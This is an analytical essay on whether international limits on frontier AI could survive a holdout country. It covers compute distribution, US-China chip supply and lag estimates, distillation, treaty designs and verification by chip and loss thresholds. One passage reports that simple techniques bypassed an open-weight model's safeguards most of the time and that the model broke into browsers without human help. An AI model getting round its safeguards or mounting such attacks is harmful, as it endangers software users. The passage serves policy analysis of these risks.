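The EU can fine any developer that sells AI in Europe, even one that trains its models elsewhere, but it has little power over a developer that doesn't need European customers. A larger group of countries would have the same problem if it agreed to limit advanced AI and one country stayed out. How much that country could undercut the limits would depend on which parts of AI development it could take over and how far its developers were behind the leaders.

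### Which parts of AI can move

| Activity | What it needs | Could a small country host it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of power, specialist staff | Only if a bigger country lets it have the chips |
| Storing and copying the trained weights | A hard drive and an internet connection | Easily |
| Serving a model to users over the internet | Many chips and a way to get paid | For a limited number of users |
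| Running a downloaded model | Anything from one chip to dozens | Yes, and so could users everywhere else |

Suppose a new frontier model, one at or near the highest level of general capability, takes 10²⁷ calculations to train, ten times the threshold in the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of measurement, performs about 400 trillion useful calculations a second during training, so a country with 1,000 of them would need about 79 years to train the model.

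The biggest data centres are far faster. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) compared SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, with one of China's largest, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the Huawei buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site has as much computing power as about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much. If each site worked on nothing else, Colossus 2 could finish the training run above in less than four weeks, while the Huawei site would need almost a year.

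Few other countries come close to the United States or China in computing capacity. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. A rich country with cheap energy can try to buy more capacity. The United Arab Emirates is building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, more than 17 times the estimate for the Huawei buildings. But the country needs American export licences for the chips, so it could shelter developers from American rules only as long as the American government allowed it. Researchers can move more easily than data centres, but they can't train much unless there are chips where they go.

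Training an AI model produces a file of weights, or trained parameters. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. They would fit on an ordinary hard drive and could be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about three and a half hours.

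Kimi K3 is harder to run than to store. Tom's Hardware reports that a recommended setup for serving it uses at least 64 AI chips, and that the best open model that fits on a single chip scores 23 points lower than the leading model on a widely used index. But small models improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

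A popular online service needs much more computing power than a private copy. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its capacity. Governments can also block payments to a service or punish the companies that buy from it, much as the United States did with online gambling, but a free download has no payments or buyers to target.

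The developer also cannot control what people do with a download. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Zhipu AI. In simulations, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic, a competitor, ran the test, but others have also found the model dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline experiment in which GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

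A small country could host a dangerous model that someone else had trained, and one published copy would let people anywhere use it. But the country would be very unlikely to have enough computing capacity to train the next such model. Limits on training therefore depend on the few countries that do, above all the United States and China.

### China's supply of chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The controls are meant to keep a rival behind, not to make AI safe, but they affect how well China could continue developing advanced AI if other countries stopped.

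China's main constraint is chips rather than electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a vast expansion of China's power supply that could help it narrow the gap with the US. But Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. One bottleneck is the fast memory that sits next to the processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

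Chinese developers can also get computing power by buying American chips when Washington permits it. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, an improved version of the H100. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues against such sales, estimating that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

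Smugglers also bring AI chips into China. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that they brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 were all H100s, they would have more computing power than the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that its AI chips were being diverted. By 3 December 2026 he had changed his mind and told a Senate hearing he believed smuggling was taking place, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

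Renting chips may matter most. A Chinese company can use those in a foreign data centre over the internet without importing anything. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports an estimate that such access gives China the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and will give it 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is 12 times the capacity of the Huawei site, so a comparison of single data centres makes China look weaker than it is. A good part of China's computing power therefore sits in countries that could turn it off if they know who the customers are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States cannot enforce even its existing policies without a scheme for checking customers' identities.

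### How far behind is China?

Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. These models therefore provide much of the evidence on how close China is to the leading American AI companies.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to score at least as well on an index combining many tests. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag measured this way grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model, which is one reason estimates differ.

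Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The gap seems to be larger in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag of the best open-weight model at six to seven months. The two estimates are based on different tests, so they don't show that the gap had widened again.

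Benchmarks may make trailing companies look closer to the leaders than they are. By Raschka's method, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out. But thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, a review on an AI blog, put it at least four months behind and probably six, partly because the model seemed better at benchmarks than at practical work. Raschka also points out that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but outsiders can't tell how good they are.

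### The dispute over distillation

Chinese developers may be so close partly because they can learn from the leaders' models. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). People disagree mainly about how much distillation helps. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington saw it as the main reason for the narrowing gap between Chinese and American AI. Two people familiar with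 the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) summarises an estimate of the American lead over China by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute estimated that the United States uses about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, which should give it a lead of about 13 months. Distillation cuts that lead roughly in half, to about six and a half months. This calculation relies on converting computing power into months of progress, and chips that Chinese companies use abroad are easy to miss. Heffernan also reports accusations that Moonshot trained partly on restricted American chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called these accusations entirely unfounded.

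People who have studied Kimi K3 closely doubt that copying explains most of it. The thezvi review says distillation from Claude clearly contributed but is "clearly nothing close to the whole story". Interconnects' *Kimi K3* credits Moonshot with good work on data, algorithms and the other usual ingredients of a larger model. If they are right, a Chinese developer could keep improving its models after the leading developers stopped, though perhaps more slowly.

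### How much time would a stop gain?

If every country but one forbids its developers to go beyond the best current models, and developers in the remaining country keep up their usual pace, the ban delays each capability beyond the limit by the length of their original lag behind the leaders. Suppose they are three months behind when the ban begins on 1 January. A capability that the leaders would have reached on 1 July then arrives on 1 October.

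The holdout might not keep up its pace, however. Once it reaches the limit, it has no stronger models to distil, and other countries may cut off its chips. Let *L* be the original lag in months, and *g* the number of months the leaders would have needed to get from the limit to some new capability. If the holdout covers that distance at a fraction *s* of the leaders' old pace, the delay is

*L* + *g*(1/*s* − 1) months.

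At half the old pace, the holdout needs 12 months to get from the limit to a capability that was six months away, and the total delay is nine months. For a capability that was a year past the limit, the delay is 15 months. But the holdout could speed up, because investors and researchers who can no longer pursue this work elsewhere may go there.

| Holdout's pace beyond the limit | Delay if it starts 3 months behind | Delay if it starts 6.5 months behind |
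|---|---|---|
| Half the leaders' old pace | 9 months | 12.5 months |
| The same pace | 3 months | 6.5 months |
| One and a half times the pace | 1 month | 4.5 months |

The table covers a capability six months past the limit. It shows that the holdout's pace after the stop can matter more than its starting position, and nobody has been able to measure that pace. The figures for distillation and chips suggest that China would slow down, but they reflect conditions in which American models keep improving and American chips keep leaking to China.

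The delay also depends on which country stays out. If the United States stays out, the leading developers carry on and the stop delays nothing. If both the United States and China stop, the remaining developers have far less computing power, and the delay could be much longer than any figure in the table. Theft could shorten the delay, because someone who steals the weights of the leaders' best model starts at the limit instead of three months behind, although they still have to get past it by themselves.

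Months are also an unreliable measure of the gap when progress is speeding up. According to Bogaart and colleagues, new computing capacity is doubling every nine months. thezvi remarks that the gap is now fewer months than before, but that "the months are denser now".

The value of a few months' delay depends on what people do with it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues say those defenders found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. Within five months, GLM-5.3, which has similarly strong abilities, was available to everyone. Uren (2026) had already argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that it was too late to keep such abilities from malicious users. Uren was right that the restriction could not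 last, but it gave defenders time to find and fix flaws, which is a real gain if the fixes reach users before the attackers do. Delay is less useful when nobody knows how to reduce the danger.

### Comply, evade or withdraw

Whether a government holds out against limits on advanced AI depends partly on how companies will respond to its rules. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, two legal scholars and a computer scientist, model these choices in *AI regulation* (2025).

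Within a single country, the government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies either comply with the rules or evade them. The government can tolerate evasion or step up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad. A company facing stricter enforcement can then withdraw from the market. The possible results are no regulation, compliance, partial evasion and withdrawal.

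Suppose complying with a rule would cost a company 20 million, and the fine for evading it is 50 million. If pursuing the company abroad would cost the government more than it thinks the harm is worth, the government won't do it. The company can predict this, so it evades the rule even though the fine is more than twice the cost of complying.

Regulation across countries can again have four results. Each country may keep its own rules and tolerate some evasion, governments may harmonise their rules, or companies may follow the rules of the strictest large market everywhere, as in the Brussels effect. Countries may also insist on rules so different that companies have to build separate products or stay away. Governments with different rules risk arbitrage if they don't enforce them across borders, and a split market if each enforces its own strictly.

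Lancieri and colleagues expected "strategic fragmentation", in which countries insist on independence over matters such as chips and training data but cooperate where they benefit from it. They thought a Brussels effect for AI was unlikely in the near future. Events since then are broadly consistent with this, but their model can fit almost any outcome, so it is hard to prove wrong. Their account of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, is more useful. A company that can persuade its own government to weaken a rule doesn't need to move to a more permissive country. Lancieri and colleagues think the French developer Mistral partly succeeded at this in the EU, and that technology companies did so in the United States.

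### The American position

In early December 2026, the United States had no binding federal law on frontier models. President Trump had rescinded several of the previous administration's safety and transparency measures in January 2025. Lancieri and colleagues thought this signaled to companies elsewhere that they could escape stricter rules by moving their operations to America.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compares three major proposals then before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

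- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain harms to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

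The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the stop in the example above. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, several times as long as China's estimated lag.

States have gone further than Congress. California has a law on safety frameworks, and New York passed a similar one in 2025 that includes a duty to report serious incidents. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some of the states that had passed them. But only Congress or a court can override a state law, not a president's order, and none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws.

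Competition with China is a standard argument against stricter regulation. After the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing its developers with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Mozilla, which supports open models, recounts in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the US government considered banning open-weight models that summer and decided against it. A ban would have kept American companies from publishing their weights, but people abroad could still have downloaded Chinese ones.

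China lets developers publish the weights of very capable models, which is the kind of permissiveness other countries find hardest to contain. It is stricter about public chatbots. Since 2023 it has required companies to put them through a security review, mainly to control their political content.

### Have AI companies moved?

United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that developers who find safety checks too burdensome might move to countries with fewer restrictions and set off a race to the bottom. It doesn't name any company that has done so. The known cases mostly involve threats, withheld products or moves made for other reasons.

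In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and it has since signed the EU's code of practice. In August 2024, OpenAI warned that a California AI safety bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the senator behind the bill, replied that it would apply to developers doing business in California wherever they were based, so leaving would not exempt them. He added that the industry had made the same prediction about California's privacy law and that it had not come true.

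Companies more often withhold a product than leave a market. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks, then restored access after adding privacy notices and an age check. In 2025, Meta excluded people and companies based in the EU from the licence for its Llama 4 models. Apple delayed its AI features in the EU until spring 2025, though it blamed a competition law. None of these companies closed its European business. Users in the EU got some products late or not at all, while the companies kept offering the same products elsewhere.

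Some Chinese companies have moved work abroad. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on Nvidia chips there. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December, and China's commerce ministry soon said it would examine whether the deal complied with the country's technology export rules. These cases show that companies will move part of their work when the gain is large enough, and that a government may try to stop them. They don't show that safety rules drive developers away, because these companies moved to get chips, foreign customers and investment.

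The fear of relocation is probably exaggerated. The leading developers depend on data centres that take years to build and on chips that need American permission to go abroad. They also depend on investors, staff and corporate customers, most of whom would not follow them to a small permissive country. Even if they moved, they would still have to follow a large market's rules on what is sold there. Threatening to leave is easy, as with other rules, but so far the leading developers have not carried out such threats. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all stayed in California after its law on safety frameworks took effect, and Anthropic had supported the bill.

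This evidence is limited because complying with the rules so far has cost developers little. Publishing a safety framework costs far less than leaving California. A ban on training anything more capable than today's best model would threaten most of what investors are paying for, and nobody has tested how a company would respond. The company might still have nowhere to go, because the government imposing the ban would control 72 percent of the computing capacity.

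A limit is also more likely to fail because customers switch to a foreign developer than because developers relocate. Tom's Hardware reports that eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programmers use hundreds of models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had made seven of them. In an earlier count, from mid-2025, closed providers took 96 percent of the revenue there, so customers were willing to pay for better models. A limit that held American models at their present level would remove that advantage within months if Chinese developers kept improving theirs.

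## What would make an international limit on AI hold?

A country that limits its AI developers risks driving their customers to foreign competitors, so a government that wants a limit has good reason to get other countries to join. Researchers have proposed three ways to do this. Some would start with voluntary standards and let laws, government purchasing and trade rules make them binding. Others want a treaty that provides for inspections and puts countries that stay out at a disadvantage. A third group thinks a central agreement is premature and would rely on a loose network of institutions.

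### Standards that harden into rules

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) proposed using existing standards bodies before building a new institution, because they already reach most of the world. By 2017, organisations in nearly 160 countries held certificates for ISO's information security standard. ISO 14001, on environmental management, had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, although getting one could cost a company over $100,000 per site. Cihon admits that ISO 14001 has not solved the larger environmental problems.

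Like Abbott and Snidal, Cihon expects standards against pollution and similar harms to need enforcement, and he proposes that existing institutions provide it. World trade rules, government contracts such as the US Defense Department's for software, and large companies' demands on their suppliers can all spread a standard. If a large market makes a standard compulsory, a multinational company may also lobby for the same rule in other countries so that local competitors face the same cost. DuPont did this with ozone-depleting chemicals, pressing for a global agreement after American law restricted them.

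Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that each AI system carry a standard label, a machine-readable file that reports its bias scores, its energy use and the origins of its training data. Developers would use the standard to show that a system meets the requirements set by law, so one file could serve regulators in several countries. The proposal is modeled on the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that became common without a treaty because the US government asked its suppliers for it.

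Under these labels, developers would have to state how much energy the final training run used. That figure could help inspectors check compliance with a limit, although the labels themselves don't limit what a model can do. An H100 chip and its cooling draw roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a run of 10²⁵ calculations on such chips needs about 10 gigawatt-hours. An inspector could compare the declared figure with the data centre's electricity bills.

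Cihon's most important caveat is that markets alone will not spread standards for fundamental research. The further an activity is from an ordinary sale, the harder it is to give anyone a reason to follow a standard for it. A hospital that buys diagnostic software can insist on a certificate, but a developer that trains a model only to speed up its own research has no customer to require one. Trade rules don't solve this problem, because they cover products and the processes for making them, and they don't oblige a country to regulate anything.

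WTO rules could work against a limit. If the international standard is weak, other countries can challenge a stricter national law as a trade barrier, although the rules make exceptions for matters such as safety and national security. Such challenges rarely become formal disputes. By 2015, WTO members had notified each other of about 25,000 measures and raised 473 concerns, but brought only six disputes.

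Standard-setting therefore suits rules about what companies sell. It is less useful for restricting the training of more powerful models, which a limit on frontier AI would have to do.

### A treaty with inspections

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe an organisation that would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. They argue that monitoring may be necessary where countries gain by undercutting each other's rules. It could range from self-reporting, which the Paris climate agreement uses, to inspections of large data centres. More intrusive monitoring is harder to agree on.

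To persuade countries to join, the organisation's members could share AI technology or computing power only with one another. They could also refuse to import AI from countries that the organisation has not certified.

Robert Trager and colleagues developed the second idea in 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes their proposal, in which an International AI Organisation would certify countries instead of companies. To be certified, a country would have to meet international standards and restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Firms would need a licence to train models above a certain size, and cloud companies could refuse to serve firms without one. The international body would only have to check that each government was meeting its obligations. But the scheme covers only civilian AI, so a government could still build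 a dangerous system for its army.

Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal, a "conditional AI safety treaty", would cover military models too. Government safety institutes would set a threshold for training computation and test each model above it during development, with access to the model's internal workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. The treaty is called conditional because governments would have to make sure that development paused if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. Stricter proposals would have the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs outright.

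The conditional treaty depends heavily on who does the testing. Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute may be able to examine the inside of a model only if the developer is in its own country, so other countries would have to trust its results. An American institute would then decide whether American companies had to pause, and its government might not want them to.

Researchers also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous, and suggests trials that would convince the public, such as testing whether the model could help non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to show that a model is safe, but accept that nobody can yet explain how an advanced system reaches its conclusions. Most development would probably continue under Righetti's approach,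 but a strict version of Miotti and Wasil's would stop most of it.

### Making refusal cost more than it gains

In the ten-firm example, a firm gained 3 by refusing to comply, whatever the others did. Suppose the parties are now ten countries, and members of an agreement deny non-members access to their markets and chips. The two largest countries are A and B. A country loses 2 if it is denied access to A, 1.5 if it is denied access to B, and 0.3 for each of the eight smaller countries that denies it access.

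| Country | Gain from refusing | Loss if all nine others are members | Loss if one large country also stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| B | 3 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| A smaller country | 3 | 5.6 | 3.6 without A, 4.1 without B |

Each country does better by complying if all the others belong. But if A never joins, B gains 3 by refusing and loses only 2.4, so it leaves. Each smaller country then stands to lose only 2.1, the value of access to the other seven, so they leave too. The agreement can survive without a few smaller countries but not without A or B.

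Starting is also difficult, because a country that complied alone would spend 4 and get back 1. An entry-into-force clause deals with this by delaying everyone's duties until enough countries have ratified. In the example, the clause should require A, B and six of the smaller countries. With those eight inside, A would lose 3.3 by leaving, B would lose 3.8, and the two remaining countries would lose 5.3 each by staying out. With only five smaller countries, A would lose exactly 3 and have no reason to stay.

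If a treaty takes effect only once enough countries have joined, signing early carries no risk, because no country has to comply until complying is its best choice. The conditional treaty's listed provisions don't include such a clause, but one would be easy to add. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It took effect in January 1989, less than 16 months after countries adopted it.

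If a treaty can't take effect until particular countries ratify it, each of those countries has a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 listed countries. The United States and China, both on the list, have signed but never ratified it, and the treaty is still not in force. An AI treaty that required their ratification could be delayed just as long. Dropping that requirement could let the treaty take effect without them, but it might then fail.

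The threat to cut off access also has to be believable. If B's breach of the agreement deprives A of cooperation worth 1, but shutting B out would cost A's exporters 1.5, A is tempted to overlook the breach. Members can reduce this temptation by making the penalty automatic, for instance by requiring membership for a chip export licence, though a government that set this condition can also waive it.

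### Banks and airlines

Ho and colleagues name the bodies that monitor money laundering and aviation safety as models. Both can affect a country's access to something it needs, though neither can fine it.

The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, and it now has about 40 members. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing. Experts from other governments review each country's laws and how well they work. FATF then publishes lists of countries with serious failings, and banks become more cautious about doing business there. In June 2000 it named 15 "non-cooperative" places and soon added others. By October 2006, all of them had changed enough to get off that list. A later International Monetary Fund study estimated that being added to FATF's "grey list" reduced the money flowing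 into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

Laws have improved more than behaviour. FATF reported in 2022 that technical compliance had risen from 36 to 76 percent in a decade, but that many countries were still ineffective in practice. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers who wanted to set up anonymous companies and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms in 182 countries. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens asked for it more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. FATF has never listed the United States, which in March 2025 stopped requiring American companies to report who owns them.

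The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets safety standards for flying and has audited governments' safety oversight since 1999. In practice, ICAO publishes its findings and each government decides which airlines to admit, although Ho and colleagues write that states keep out flights from places without ICAO certification. Since the early 1990s, the United States has checked for itself whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards. If a regulator fails, its airlines can't add flights to the United States.

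In 2015, ICAO put a red flag on Thailand because its regulator supervised airlines badly. Japan and South Korea blocked new Thai flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand overhauled its regulator and re-examined its airlines. ICAO removed the flag in 2017, though the American downgrade lasted until 2025. ICAO flagged Russia in 2022, after the country had put hundreds of leased foreign aircraft on its own register without the owners' consent. Russia reacted differently, and its airlines kept flying many of the aircraft at home, where they had a large market and didn't need another country's permission.

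The two bodies had the most influence over countries that depended on others. That is encouraging for an AI agreement that already includes the United States and China, because almost every other country needs chips or cloud services from one of them. The precedents are much less useful for getting those two countries to join.

### A network without a centre

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is too early for a central body because AI changes quickly, nobody knows all its uses or risks, and governments want different things from it. It argues instead for many overlapping groups of governments, companies and researchers, so that the failure of one does not stop the rest. The paper compares this to the internet, whose traffic can take another route when a link breaks.

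Their best example is the voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 agreed on in 2023. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, then built a system for companies to report how they follow the code, and 49 governments outside the G7 formed a group to support it. All of this happened within two years and without a treaty. But the code is only a request that developers describe what they do, and nobody loses access to anything by ignoring it.

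Overlapping institutions help with sharing information, because a second report on the same risk can correct the first. But they can weaken a limit, because a developer can choose the most lenient forum. Kerry and colleagues recognise that different national rules may allow arbitrage or a race to the bottom. They want governments to make their rules more compatible, which would help companies that want to comply but wouldn't stop a company that is unwilling to.

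Government AI safety institutes are the part of this network most relevant to a limit. Nine countries and the EU launched a joint network of these institutes in November 2024, without China. They agreed on broad qualities for risk assessments, such as transparency and reproducibility, and began testing models together. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered several languages and AI agents that act on a user's behalf.

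In December 2025 the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits, because by then the group had developed some shared practice in running and reporting tests but had not agreed on a result that would require a developer to stop. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe.

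### Measuring what the limit restricts

Countries can't keep to a limit unless they measure the same thing in the same way, so a limit needs a standard first. Most treaty proposals would measure the computation used in training. Scholefield and colleagues list suggested thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations. One H100 chip could do 10²¹ in about a month, so enforcing that threshold could mean monitoring individual chips. Reaching 10²⁵ in a month would take about 10,000 of them.

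Any such threshold goes out of date. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have to drop to 10²⁴ after two years to catch equally capable models. Some researchers want to revise the threshold every couple of months, but a treaty would hardly work if countries had to renegotiate it that often.

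Developers also use computing power for experiments, safety research and serving customers. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that a limit on the computing used to improve AI needs a standard definition of what counts, because companies could otherwise relabel their work to avoid it. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but would leave it no spare computing power for safety research. Westover and Sheffield therefore allow exceptions, but count an activity towards the limit when in doubt.

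OpenAI has proposed measuring the model itself. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* for a measure called perplexity. A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens and predicts each one from those before it. If *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p_N*).

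Engineers also call this number the loss, and it falls as predictions improve. A model that always gave the correct token a 50 percent chance would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. OpenAI's figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began solving open mathematical problems. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

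Under this proposal, developers would agree not to pass a certain loss until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to the tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, supported the plan on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step. They also described what amounts to a prisoner's dilemma, saying that OpenAI's pause in September had hurt it competitively and that shared standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind.

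In his reply of 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and a limit on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results and that loss does not capture.

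OpenAI's history supports the first objection. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more useful. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki accepts that perplexity does not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning, and wants to use it alongside other measurements.

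A limit on loss is also hard to apply across companies. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 80, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. Their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, so a limit of 0.9 would stop only one of them. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this. Agreeing on a test text is harder. OpenAI measured its figures on its own internal code, which outsiders can't see. If it published the code, models could train on it and appear better than they were.

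PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also doubts that different developers' scores are comparable. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. The proposal also does not specify the milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Other tests could make up for some of perplexity's faults, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are getting harder to measure.

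### What inspectors could check

A penalty deters a country from cheating only if the country expects to get caught. In the ten-country example, A gains 3 by cheating and loses 3.9 if the others find out and shut it out, so the chance of detection must be above 77 percent to deter it. For B the figure is 68 percent, and for a smaller country 54 percent. Deterring the country that depends least on the others therefore takes the most reliable inspection, and that country is also in the best position to refuse inspection.

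Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible way to verify an AI agreement, followed by remote sensing, inspections and devices built into chips. These records can show who bought chips, though smugglers avoid leaving them. Satellites can find large data centres but give only a rough idea of their size, which is why Epoch AI's estimate for the Huawei site has a wide range. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that inspectors can physically examine aircraft and nuclear enrichment plants, but outsiders see little of what happens inside a data centre.

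A chip could help confirm its location. A trusted computer would send it a coded message and time the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software for locating its chips.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer keeps records of the training run, and inspectors pick some snapshots and check that the recorded run could have produced them. If a secret run occupied 1 percent of a country's chips, checking 300 chips at random would find at least one chip from that run 95 percent of the time. Large violations are therefore fairly easy to catch, but only on chips the inspectors know about.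 Scholefield and colleagues add that hardware methods need more research and may require replacing or modifying chips already in use.

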